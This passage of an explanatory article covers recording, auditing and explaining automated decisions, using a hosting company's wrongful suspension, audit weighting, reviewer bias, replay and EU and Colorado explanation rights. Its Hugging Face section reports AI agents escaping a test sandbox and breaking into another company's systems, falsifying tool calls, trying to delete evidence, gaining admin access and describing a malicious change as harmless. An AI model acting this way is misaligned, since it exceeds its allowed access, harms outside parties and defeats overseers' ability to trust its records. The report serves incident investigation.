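| Mostly cases that are easy to predict | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All negative cases, half of the positive ones | 0.84 | 0.61 | Model seems to overstate the risk |
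| All positive cases, half of the negative ones | 0.84 | 0.86 | Model seems to understate the risk |

In the simulation, AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was distorted when the visibility of an outcome depended on the information the model used, but calibration was unaffected. When visibility depended on the right answer, calibration looked wrong and AUROC stayed correct.

Both problems occur at the hosting company. Its human reviewers see only the "abusive" verdicts in which the agent had lower confidence, and these resemble the hard cases. Whether a customer appeals depends on the right answer, because innocent customers appeal more often. The agent's verdict was right for only 40% of the customers who appealed, compared with 70% of all suspended customers.

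The reassuring result about calibration relies on the simulated model being perfect, which the hosting company's agent isn't. If the company checked only suspensions, it would find 70% of the verdicts at 0.95 right instead of the pooled 88%, even though it had selected the cases by a recorded field. Calibration measured on selected cases can therefore be misleading even when the log contains everything that determined the selection.

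Corbin and colleagues also simulated a real use. They trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a laboratory test (haematocrit, troponin I or sodium) would be abnormal. In the simulation, an alert advised doctors not to order a test if the model was sufficiently sure of the result. The researchers then deleted the results of those tests, as if no doctor had ordered them.

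The remaining tests were the ones with results that were hard for the models to predict. AUROC calculated from them was up to 20% below the true figure, although the models had not changed. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might scrap a tool whose measured AUROC had dropped because the tool was working as intended.

### Withholding an action at random

The paper proposes withholding alerts at random with a known probability, for example 5%. When an alert is withheld, the doctor orders the test as usual and the result enters the log. At 5%, each of these results counts 20 times (1 / 0.05), because it represents 20 cases in which the model would trigger an alert. In the simulation, the weighted AUROC recovered the true value at every threshold and withholding probability tested. Lower probabilities made the estimate less precise, because at 1% each result counts 100 times and a few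 unusual patients can change the estimate.

The hosting company could do the same by leaving online 5% of the accounts that its rule selects for suspension, or 50 a month. About 35 of them would be abusive. Their fake login pages would keep collecting passwords, and their malware would keep spreading to visitors who never agreed to take part in an experiment. This would be unsafe unless a human reviewed the cases within minutes. It would also be hard to justify to the shop's owner, because her site would have gone offline while a random number kept another site with the same evidence against it online.

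The company could exempt malware and fake login pages, but the resulting estimate wouldn't cover them, because weighting can't represent cases that have no chance of being withheld.

The company rarely needs to withhold a suspension to find out whether it was correct, because the evidence store keeps a copy of the suspended page and an expert can judge it afterwards. Withholding makes more sense for closures. The company can send a random 5% of the reports it would have closed to a reviewer first, which uses staff time but doesn't take anyone offline by chance.

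### Weighting an audit

An audit that samples suspensions at a higher rate than closures needs to weight its results. The hosting company would need to do this if it audited 20% of its 1,000 suspensions, 5% of its 8,000 closures, and all 1,000 cases that went to a human.

The general method for setting the weights is inverse probability weighting. Let *πᵢ* be the probability that case *i* enters the audit. If it does, it counts 1/*πᵢ* times, and otherwise it counts zero times. Its average count is therefore *πᵢ* × 1/*πᵢ* = 1, the same as if experts had reviewed every case once. This gives the estimate

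error rate = (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over audited cases with a wrong verdict) / (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over all audited cases)

The numbers below are invented. "Wrong" refers to the agent's verdict, whatever a human later decided.

| Group | Decisions | Audited | Audit probability | Weight | Wrong in the audit | Weighted number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
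| Closures | 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | 67 | 1,340 |
| Human-reviewed cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 290 | 290 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,600 | | | 417 | 1,930 |

Without weights, the error rate would be 417 / 1,600, or 26.1%. With weights, it is (300 + 1,340 + 290) / 10,000, or 19.3%, which matches the earlier uniform audit. The unweighted figure is too high because closures, where the agent makes fewer errors, are 80% of decisions but only 25% of the audit. By the weighted estimate, the company wrongly closes about 1,340 reports a month, more than four times its number of wrongful suspensions, and its appeal figures include none of these wrongful closures.

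The overall figure has a margin of about 3 percentage points with the 1,600 reviews, compared with 2.4 with the 1,000 uniform ones, because most of the 1,600 covered a group that makes up a tenth of the company's decisions. But the margin for suspensions falls from 9 points to about 6. Closures cause nearly all the remaining uncertainty, and one extra error among the 400 audited closures raises the estimate by 20 errors a month.

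Analysts can weight audited cases correctly only if the log stores each case's audit probability. If the company doubles the audit rate for closures from 5% to 10% in October, each closure audited at the new rate should count ten times. An analyst who still used a weight of 20 would report about twice as many wrong closures as there were. The company should store the probability for every decision when it makes the random draw, including decisions it doesn't select.

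The record must also show why an expert examined the case. If an expert reviews the shop owner's suspension because she complained, that review has no known probability of selection and doesn't belong in the weighted estimate unless the random draw also picked her case. If it did, the review is included with the weight from the draw.

### Reviewers who follow the agent

Weighting corrects for which cases the company audits, but not for outcomes that were recorded incorrectly. Automation bias is a common source of these errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. If reviewers see the agent's verdict and accept 20 of the 60 erroneous suspensions in the audit as correct, the measured error rate falls from 30% to 20%.

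Wrong AI suggestions can strongly affect even specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

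Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how showing people a model's suggestions changes the model's apparent performance. Groups of five online workers assigned themes to 200 conversation excerpts, some with GPT-4's suggestions on the screen and some without. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority's choices using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, but it scored 0.47 against people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against people who had. Showing the suggestions didn't save time.

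The task was subjective and the workers weren't experts, so the effect may be smaller for specialists judging a fake login page. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and evidence of the bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. However, the radiologists are a clear reason not to rely on expertise alone.

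The design of the review screen can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. If the hosting company's reviewers can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, they will probably agree too often. The company should ask for a short reason in both cases.

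A better safeguard is blind review, in which reviewers decide before they see the agent's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, annotators saw the model's answer only after making their own judgement, and an expert later resolved the disagreements. The hosting company also has to hide the agent's action, because a reviewer who receives only suspended accounts can work out that the agent returned "abusive". It should therefore mix suspensions and closures in one queue.

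### Reviewers who disagree

Blind reviewers can still be wrong, and comparing two of them shows how often the right verdict is in doubt. In blind double review, two experts judge the same case, and neither sees the agent's verdict or the other's decision. Suppose they do this for the 200 audited suspensions:

| | Second expert: abusive | Second expert: not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: abusive | 120 | 18 |
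| First expert: not abusive | 18 | 44 |

The experts agree on 164 cases, or 82%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both consider most of the sites abusive. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each expert calls 69% of the sites abusive, so two people guessing at those rates would agree in 0.69² + 0.31² = 57.2% of cases. The experts agree in 82% of cases, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Schroeder and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but works for larger groups. Without AI help, the workers in their study reached only low to medium agreement.

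The 36 disputed cases matter more than kappa for the company's estimate. Both experts consider the agent wrong in another 44 cases. Its error rate is therefore 22% if it was right in every disputed case and 40% if it was wrong in all of them. If a third expert sides against the agent in 16 of the disputed cases, the total rises to 60 and the rate to 30%. The company should keep all three judgements in the record, because a final label such as "not abusive" wouldn't show how close the decision was.

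High agreement doesn't prove that the outcomes are right. Beck and colleagues warn that it can overstate quality when reviewers have seen the same AI suggestion. Experts who haven't seen the suggestion can also share a misconception, such as a belief that any bank form on a small shop's site is fake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that biased labels can't be detected from such records alone, and that finding them usually takes domain experts or a specially designed study. The hosting company could ask the bank about a sample of the forms.

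Weighting the audit results also increases the effect of expert mistakes. If the experts wrongly reject 2% of the 333 correct closures in the audit, they add about seven errors that didn't happen. Each counts 20 times, so the monthly estimate of errors rises by about 130.

### Actions that change the event

A recorded outcome can be wrong even when everyone observes the facts correctly, because the company's action may have changed what happened. Suppose the agent logs its confidence that a site will send spam next week. The company suspends the site, it sends no spam, and the log records a false alarm. The agent therefore appears less accurate as the company gets better at stopping spammers.

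D'Amour explains a notation that avoids this confusion. *Y*(*d*) is the outcome that would follow if the company took decision *d*. The agent predicts *Y*(leave online), but if the company suspends the site, it observes only *Y*(suspend). It can't observe both for the same site in the same week.

The event in the shop's record avoids the problem because "the reported page is a fake login page" refers to the page as it was before the company acted, and a suspension can't change the stored screenshot. Where possible, a company should define events this way and save the evidence before it acts. A lender can't do this because repayment happens after its decision. To learn whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay, it would have to lend to some of them.

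Even using the notation requires assuming that a decision about one case doesn't affect another. But a spammer whose account is shut down may open three more, with sites that would not otherwise have existed.

### Facts nobody recorded

The weighted audit works because the company sets each decision's probability of being selected. For appeals, complaints and reviews that employees choose to make, the company can only estimate that probability from recorded fields. The estimate fails if selection depended on something outside the log.

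*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports on three models trained to detect heart trouble from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive examination of the heart. Among patients who had this examination, the models predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who did not, their AUROC for serious heart problems or death within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

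According to the researchers, doctors order the examination for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. The tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually ill, and a model given only ECGs learns to associate a normal one with illness. The comparison between the two AUROC figures isn't exact, because they are for different events and treatment may have changed what happened to the tested patients.

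A simulation in the same paper isolates the cause. The unweighted model had an AUROC of 0.378 among untested cases. Weighting by the information available to the model didn't change it, but weighting by the true reasons for testing, including the hidden one, raised it to 0.638. An analyst working from a real log can't make that correction if nobody recorded the hidden reason.

The hosting company could run into the same problem with its closures. Of the 4,000 closures at a confidence of 0.95, 7.5% are actually wrong, compared with 26% of the 4,000 at lower confidence. Suppose support staff reopen 400 of the less confident closures at random and find 104 errors. They reopen closures at 0.95 only when someone phones and persuades them to, and nobody logs these calls. They reopen 100 this way and find 40 errors.

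Among the reopened cases, the confident closures look worse: 40% were wrong, compared with 26% of the others. Weighting by confidence counts each of the 100 reopened confident closures 40 times, which gives an estimate of 1,600 errors when there were actually 300. Logging the calls would reveal this bias but wouldn't remove it, because confident closures that didn't prompt a call could never be reviewed.

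The range can sometimes be narrowed by comparing employees who reopen reports at different rates. Suppose the company assigns closed reports at random to two employees who decide for themselves which to reopen. One reopens 30% of hers and finds that 10% of all her closures were wrong, so the true error rate lies between 10% and 80%. The other reopens 60% and finds 14%, so the rate lies between 14% and 54%. Because the reports were assigned at random, both employees have the same underlying error rate, apart from chance, so it must lie between 14% and 54%. Chen and colleagues show that getting an exact figure this way requires further assumptions about how unrecorded facts influence decisions, and they consider those assumptions too strong for many real cases.

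A random audit avoids this for future decisions, but only if the evidence survives. If the experts can't judge 20 of the 400 audited closures because the page viewer saved a blank screen, those 20 represent 400 closures a month that could be right or wrong. The company can't assume they resemble the rest, since a criminal who hides a page from the agent also hides it from the audit. It should mark them as "could not be established" and report the range of possible results.

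## Answering a later question about one decision

A random audit can establish that about 30% of the hosting company's suspensions are wrong, but not whether the online shop's suspension was one of them. The shop's owner will ask about that one decision, as will any lawyer or regulator who takes up her complaint. Most questions about a past decision are of six kinds.

| Question | Stored material it needs | How the company can answer it for the shop |
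|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Times, action and execution result, plus the account service's own log | Put the events in order and compare the two logs |
| What did the agent know? | Copies of everything it received, including search results | Open the evidence stored under D-20731 |
| Which rule applied? | The rule's text on that day, the verdict and the confidence | Apply rule 5 to "abusive" at 0.95 |
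| Who approved it? | Reviewer, times and what the reviewer saw; if nobody reviewed the case, who approved the rule | Look up who approved rule 5 |
| What would have changed the result? | The rule, the stored inputs and the same version of the agent | Recalculate the rule, then run the agent again with one item changed |
| Was it right? | The evidence, and an outcome with its source | Have a person examine the stored page |

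"Why did you suspend me?" could mean any of these questions. An employee who replies "under suspension rule 5" has answered the third, but the owner probably wanted to know whether anybody had looked at her site.

A version number helps only while the company still has that version. If someone overwrites rule 5 with rule 6 in October, nobody can look up what the entry "suspension rule 5" refers to, so the company has to archive the text of every rule and prompt. It also has to record who approved them. Although no human approved the shop's suspension, somebody approved the rule that made it possible, and the head of support gave the agent permission to suspend accounts. Without those two entries, the company could attribute the suspension only to the system.

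### Reconstruction, replay and a fresh explanation

In a reconstruction, an investigator works out what happened from material that the software stored at the time. In a replay, the company gives the agent the same inputs again, with the suspension tool disconnected, and the agent decides again. For a fresh explanation, someone asks a language model why the company suspended the shop, and the model writes an answer from whatever it is given.

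Reconstruction is enough to answer the first four questions. Replay helps with the fifth because it shows how the agent tends to handle the case when one item changes, but it can't show whether the verdict was right. A fresh explanation adds no evidence on any of the six questions.

All three can end up as similar-looking paragraphs in the same file. A complaints officer who reads "the agent suspended the account because the page imitated a bank" can't tell whether that sentence came from the September record or from a model in March. The company should label each paragraph with its method and date.

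### Why a replay may give another verdict

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A different token early in the run can lead the agent to a different search and then to a different verdict. Setting the randomness to zero makes replays more alike, but tiny differences in how the provider's computers round numbers can still change which token is chosen when the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities.

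The model that made the decision may also be unavailable, because providers retire old releases and a company that rents a model can't keep a copy. The company can replay the case on a newer release, but that shows only how the newer release would decide.

Tools and data change too. The shop's page may be different if the agent reopens it in November. The company can avoid this by giving the agent the stored results from September. This works until the agent requests something it didn't request the first time, such as the bank's list of approved plug-ins. The replay should stop there and count as incomplete. Returning an empty result would be worse, because the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong.

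A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If an agent returns "abusive" for some case in 60% of runs, one replay will return a different verdict 40% of the time. Three replays will all return "abusive" 22% of the time (0.6³), and an investigator could easily mistake that agreement for a stable verdict. Even 20 identical verdicts are compatible with a 14% chance of a different one on any given run.

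The company replayed the unchanged shop case 20 times and got an "abusive" verdict 19 times. The 95% Wilson interval for the long-run share of "abusive" verdicts is 76% to 99%, so the verdict was fairly stable, though wrong. The company shouldn't count the original run as a twenty-first, because it chose the case based on that run's result.

The action can vary much more between replays than the verdict does. Suppose the agent stated a confidence of 0.95 in 13 of those 19 replays and 0.85 in the other six.

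| Result under rule 5 | Replays |
|---|---|
| Suspended at once | 13 |
| Sent to a human | 6 |
| Report closed | 1 |

On these invented figures, the shop had about a 65% chance of going offline without human review, with an interval of 43% to 82%. In roughly a third of runs, the rule would have left the site online, at least until someone reviewed it. An investigator who logged only the replays' verdicts would miss this. The company should run the replays as soon as a customer disputes a decision, while the provider still offers the model.

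### A reply to the shop's owner

The owner writes: "Why did you take my shop offline, and did anyone check first?" A support employee can answer from the sample record.

1. **Find the decision.** The owner quotes D-20731 from the company's letter. The employee confirms that the record belongs to account 4471 and that the person asking controls that account.
2. **Put the events in order.** The complaint arrived at 13:57:40, the agent saved its screenshot at 14:01:48 and reached a verdict at 14:02:10, and the suspension ran a second later. The account service's own log has the same time. Employee E-12 restored the account three days later at 10:20, so the shop was offline for about 68 hours.
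3. **List what the agent had.** It had the complaint, the screenshot, the page's source code and the account's opening date. The source code named the bank's payment plug-in, but the agent didn't cite it.
4. **Apply the rule.** The archived text of rule 5 allows immediate suspension for an "abusive" verdict at 0.9 or more, and the agent stated 0.95.
5. **Look for a human.** Nobody reviewed the case before the suspension.
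6. **Check the outcome.** E-12 found that the page was harmless. E-12 knew the agent's verdict, which would be a reason for a second, blind review if the company were about to tell the owner that the suspension was justified. Here E-12 disagreed with the agent, and the source code supports E-12.
7. **Take out what concerns other people.** The complainant's name stays in the file.

The reply could then read:

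> On 14 September at 14:02, our system suspended your site after a complaint that one of its pages imitated a bank's login page. No employee looked at the case first. Our rule allows this when our automated agent estimates the probability of abuse at 90% or more, and its estimate was 95%. Its stated reason was that the page showed a bank's logo and asked for a password at an address that was not the bank's. This was our mistake. The page belonged to the bank's own payment plug-in, and the agent had the page's code, which named the plug-in. We restored your site on 17 September at 10:20.

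Every sentence comes from the record or the stored evidence. The employee writes "the reason it gave" because the stated reason may not be what caused the verdict.

If the owner asks what would have changed the result, the employee can tell her that, under the rule, a person would certainly have decided if the agent's confidence had been below 0.9. The company can only estimate the effect of an unverified sentence in the complaint. When it removed the sentence in replays, the agent returned "abusive" nine times out of 20 instead of 19. The employee can tell her this without repeating the sentence, which might identify the complainant.

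She may also ask whether the agent looked for earlier complaints against her. The record doesn't show whether it did, so the employee has to write that the company doesn't know. Asking the model would produce a more satisfying answer, but nobody could check whether that answer was true.

### A credit score that did not fit the refusal

EU law gives some people a right to this kind of answer. In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

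Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless considered that the company had met its duty, so CK went back to court.

According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet in the actual profiling she had been rated as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. It asked the Court of Justice whether she had a right to check the information, since a right of access would be of little use if companies could answer with incorrect information.

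The Vienna court's expert thought CK would need the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that led to each value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, so the hosting company couldn't comply by sending the owner a trace.

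In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggests telling people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The hosting company therefore couldn't refuse an explanation outright just because the file names a complainant.

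The judgment is about explaining decisions, but a company can explain what it actually applied only if it has kept the inputs, the score and the cut-off it used at the time. If the hosting company recalculated the shop's confidence with a newer model and got 0.65, it might tell the owner that a human must have reviewed her case, when nobody had. Two companies were involved in CK's refusal, so one would have needed to keep the score it delivered and the other the score it received. Comparing the two entries would have shown whether the disclosed score was the one behind the refusal.

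The right covers only people, not companies, and only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The shop's suspension probably qualifies if the owner trades under her own name, since no human took part and the suspension cut off her sales. It's unclear how a company would describe the "principles" that a language model applied. The hosting company can state its rule exactly, but for the model it can offer little more than the inputs, the stated reasons and the results of replays.

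#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

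Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, the wording doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. It could therefore cover a loan refusal by a bank employee who has read an AI system's score, and the bank would need a record of what the employee saw. Like the Act's logging duty, this provision probably doesn't cover the hosting company's suspensions.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide to this year's amendments, notes that the Act's general application date has not moved. But the amendments postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, so it's doubtful whether anyone can make practical use of Article 86 before then. A deployer who wants to be safe should be able to answer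 Article 86 requests now.

### Suspensions that nobody could review

An explanation can also fail because the reviewer never receives the material behind the decision. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. By the end of March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, but it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

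Those figures are correct, but they exaggerate the gap. The Centre could take only a little over 5,000 of the requests. It doesn't cover hacked accounts or impersonation, for example, and some users send too little information. The fairer comparison is fewer than 150 out of more than 5,000, or under 3%. Some cases were probably still open, because the Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision.

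When a user disputes an account suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without examining the suspension. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win and stay locked out. The Centre says it receives messages from frustrated users every week.

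It describes the platforms as unable or unwilling to provide the content, and gives three accounts of what happens:

- Some platforms reply that they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied everything that the platforms agreed was necessary to identify it.
- Others send something else, such as the short description on the user's profile.
- In some instances, they argue that repeated sharing of possibly violating content falls outside the article of the law that gives users this right. The Centre considers that wrong.

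Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram cases. Responding to the Centre's previous report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has sent its first pieces of content, so the privacy problem was at least partly solvable.

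Nobody outside the platforms can tell how often the content was lost rather than withheld. A decision record that links each suspension to a stored copy of the offending post would prevent the loss, but it wouldn't help when a platform withholds a post it still has. The last post alone may also not be enough. If a platform suspends someone after five violations, a reviewer needs to see all five and the rule for counting them.

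The Centre disagreed with 35% of the suspensions it could examine. This figure is also based on selective labels, because the Centre saw only cases whose records the platforms had kept and were willing to share. Platforms may find it easier to send content that plainly breaks the rules. If so, the rate of disagreement would be higher among the missing cases.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, investigators had far more records to work with. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.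 OpenAI published its own technical report in August 2026.

| Preserved material | What investigators could establish | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with their working text | Why many agents joined in, and that they recognised the attack was outside their task | Most transcripts lack a little of the agent's activity, and some end early |
| 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Whether agents had altered or deleted any entries |
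| Start and end times of each run | The approximate order of events | The exact time of most actions |
| Files the agents had kept in an outside account | A link to Hugging Face's own investigation | Any effect that left no trace in the files and logs examined |

The last row shows how two separate records can complete each other. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in by an unknown attacker. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. According to OpenAI, the matching credentials suggested that both companies might be investigating the same incident, and the other details made this more likely.

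METR also checked how complete its material was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The hosting company could do the same by drawing 100 suspensions at random from the account service's log and looking for the decision record for each one.

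The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. If each entry had included a time, they could have skipped this work.

Agents had tampered with some of the evidence by deliberately falsifying tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers also saw agents try to delete messages, but never saw them succeed. They couldn't rule out successful deletions, because agents had gained administrator access to the board's system by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

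OpenAI's report contains several findings of "no evidence", for instance no evidence that the agents affected the outside organisation beyond one user's account. Such a finding is only as strong as the logs investigators searched. It is much weaker than a statement that nothing happened, and a company answering a customer should make clear which of the two it is claiming.

METR's researchers couldn't replay the agents' decisions because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the model either. METR's researchers could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't change one item in a case and see whether the same model still joined the attack.

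The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to have agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in it. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

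The researchers spot-checked what they could, but METR acknowledges that they had to rely substantially on these agents. A model's summary of a log carries the same risk as any newly generated explanation, so readers need to be able to trace each of its claims to a log entry.

### Recovering facts from missing logs

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because a company copied it into an email or a support ticket without the technical details. Nian and colleagues tested how much an auditor can still infer in that situation. Groups of four to six agents wrote a text together, and the auditor received it without the agents' names, the boundaries between their contributions or the logs of which agent had called which.

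Their method, implicit execution tracing, must be set up before the agents write. As each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift the probabilities of the agent's words. An auditor with the register of keys can later use the resulting statistical patterns to work out which agent probably wrote each passage.

| What the auditor tried to recover | Result |
|---|---|
| Which agent wrote each token | 81.8% to 86.7% correct |
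| Where each agent's passage began and ended | Overlap of 0.814 to 0.843 with the true passages |
| The order in which agents' passages followed one another | Similarity of 0.912 to 0.949 to the true order |

Overlap here means the number of tokens in both the recovered and the true passage, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the true passage runs from token 1 to 100 and the auditor recovers tokens 11 to 110, the overlap is 90 / 110, or 0.82. An accuracy of 81.8% to 86.7% means the auditor would assign between 133 and 182 of every 1,000 tokens to the wrong agent. That is accurate enough to suggest which agent to investigate, but it would be weak evidence for blaming one agent for a single sentence.

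The researchers also damaged the material by removing all agent identifiers, shuffling the boundaries between turns, or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. With all identifiers removed, the method correctly attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of cases at the agent level, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the comparison methods. This is a clear improvement, but the method still failed in more than three-quarters of cases.

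Nian and colleagues describe limits on what the method can replace. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from how the agents passed work to each other. It can't establish whether the agents followed a policy or repair a record that someone has altered. It also doesn't work on text written before anyone installed it, and a company that rents its model may have no way to adjust the word probabilities.

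If the hosting company had two agents, one to examine pages and one to write letters, the method might show which one had called the shop's page fake. The company still couldn't recover the screenshot, the 0.95 or the text of rule 5 from the letter.

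## Reporting to affected customers

The shop's owner learned why her site was offline only because she asked the company. Most affected customers never ask, so the company has to tell them unprompted. It can produce three different reports from its log.

| Report | Reader | What it must contain | Fields that supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual notice | One customer | What the company did and when, why, the part automation played, and how to object | Action, times, reasons, rule, human review, decision identifier |
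| Periodic report | All customers and the public | How many decisions of each kind the company made, how many proved wrong in a random audit, and how uncertain that figure is | Verdict, action, outcome and its source, audit probability, versions |
| Fault notice | Everyone a fault touched | What went wrong, from when to when, what the company knows about this customer's case, and what it will do | Versions, times, account, action, outcome |

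Individual notices and reports of the overall error rate can't replace each other. A customer who reads that 30% of suspensions are wrong still doesn't know whether hers was, and even a thousand accurate notices about individual cases don't establish the error rate.

### Individual notices in Colorado

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence a decision about a person in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. If the decision goes against the person, the company that used the tool has 30 days to provide:

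- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's role in it
- a simple way to request more, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

An employer whose agent rejects an applicant on 4 January would have to send this by 3 February. If the employer never logged which version of the agent handled the application, it may be unable to provide that information on request.

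The rights are correction and human review. Under the act, correction covers factual errors in personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under such a rule, the shop's owner could have a wrong account opening date corrected, but not the 0.95. To challenge the 0.95, she would need human review, which a company must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. The reviewer in the gardening firm's case, who approved 60 suspensions in ten minutes without opening the page, would fail to meet at least two of these requirements.

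The hosting company appears to be outside the act, because hosting isn't one of the seven areas and the act also excludes content moderation, spam filtering and cybersecurity. The act is still a useful model for a notice.

The attorney general's rules fill in the details. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) sets out the deadlines in the draft of 6 October:

| Step | Deadline in the October draft |
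|---|---|
| Notice of an adverse outcome | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer to a request for more information about the tool | 15 days |
| Answer to a request for data or a correction | 45 days |
| Acknowledgement of a request for human review | 10 days |
| Completed human review | 45 days |

The same draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and reached a matching result. The company can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the person independently analysed substantial primary evidence. That is hard to show unless the log records what the person opened and for how long.

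Colorado adopted final rules in late November, and a company should check the deadlines above against them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that under the rules, a tool may count as influential when its output filters or narrows what a human later considers, even if a manager makes the final choice. The rules also cover decisions about existing loans and state when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

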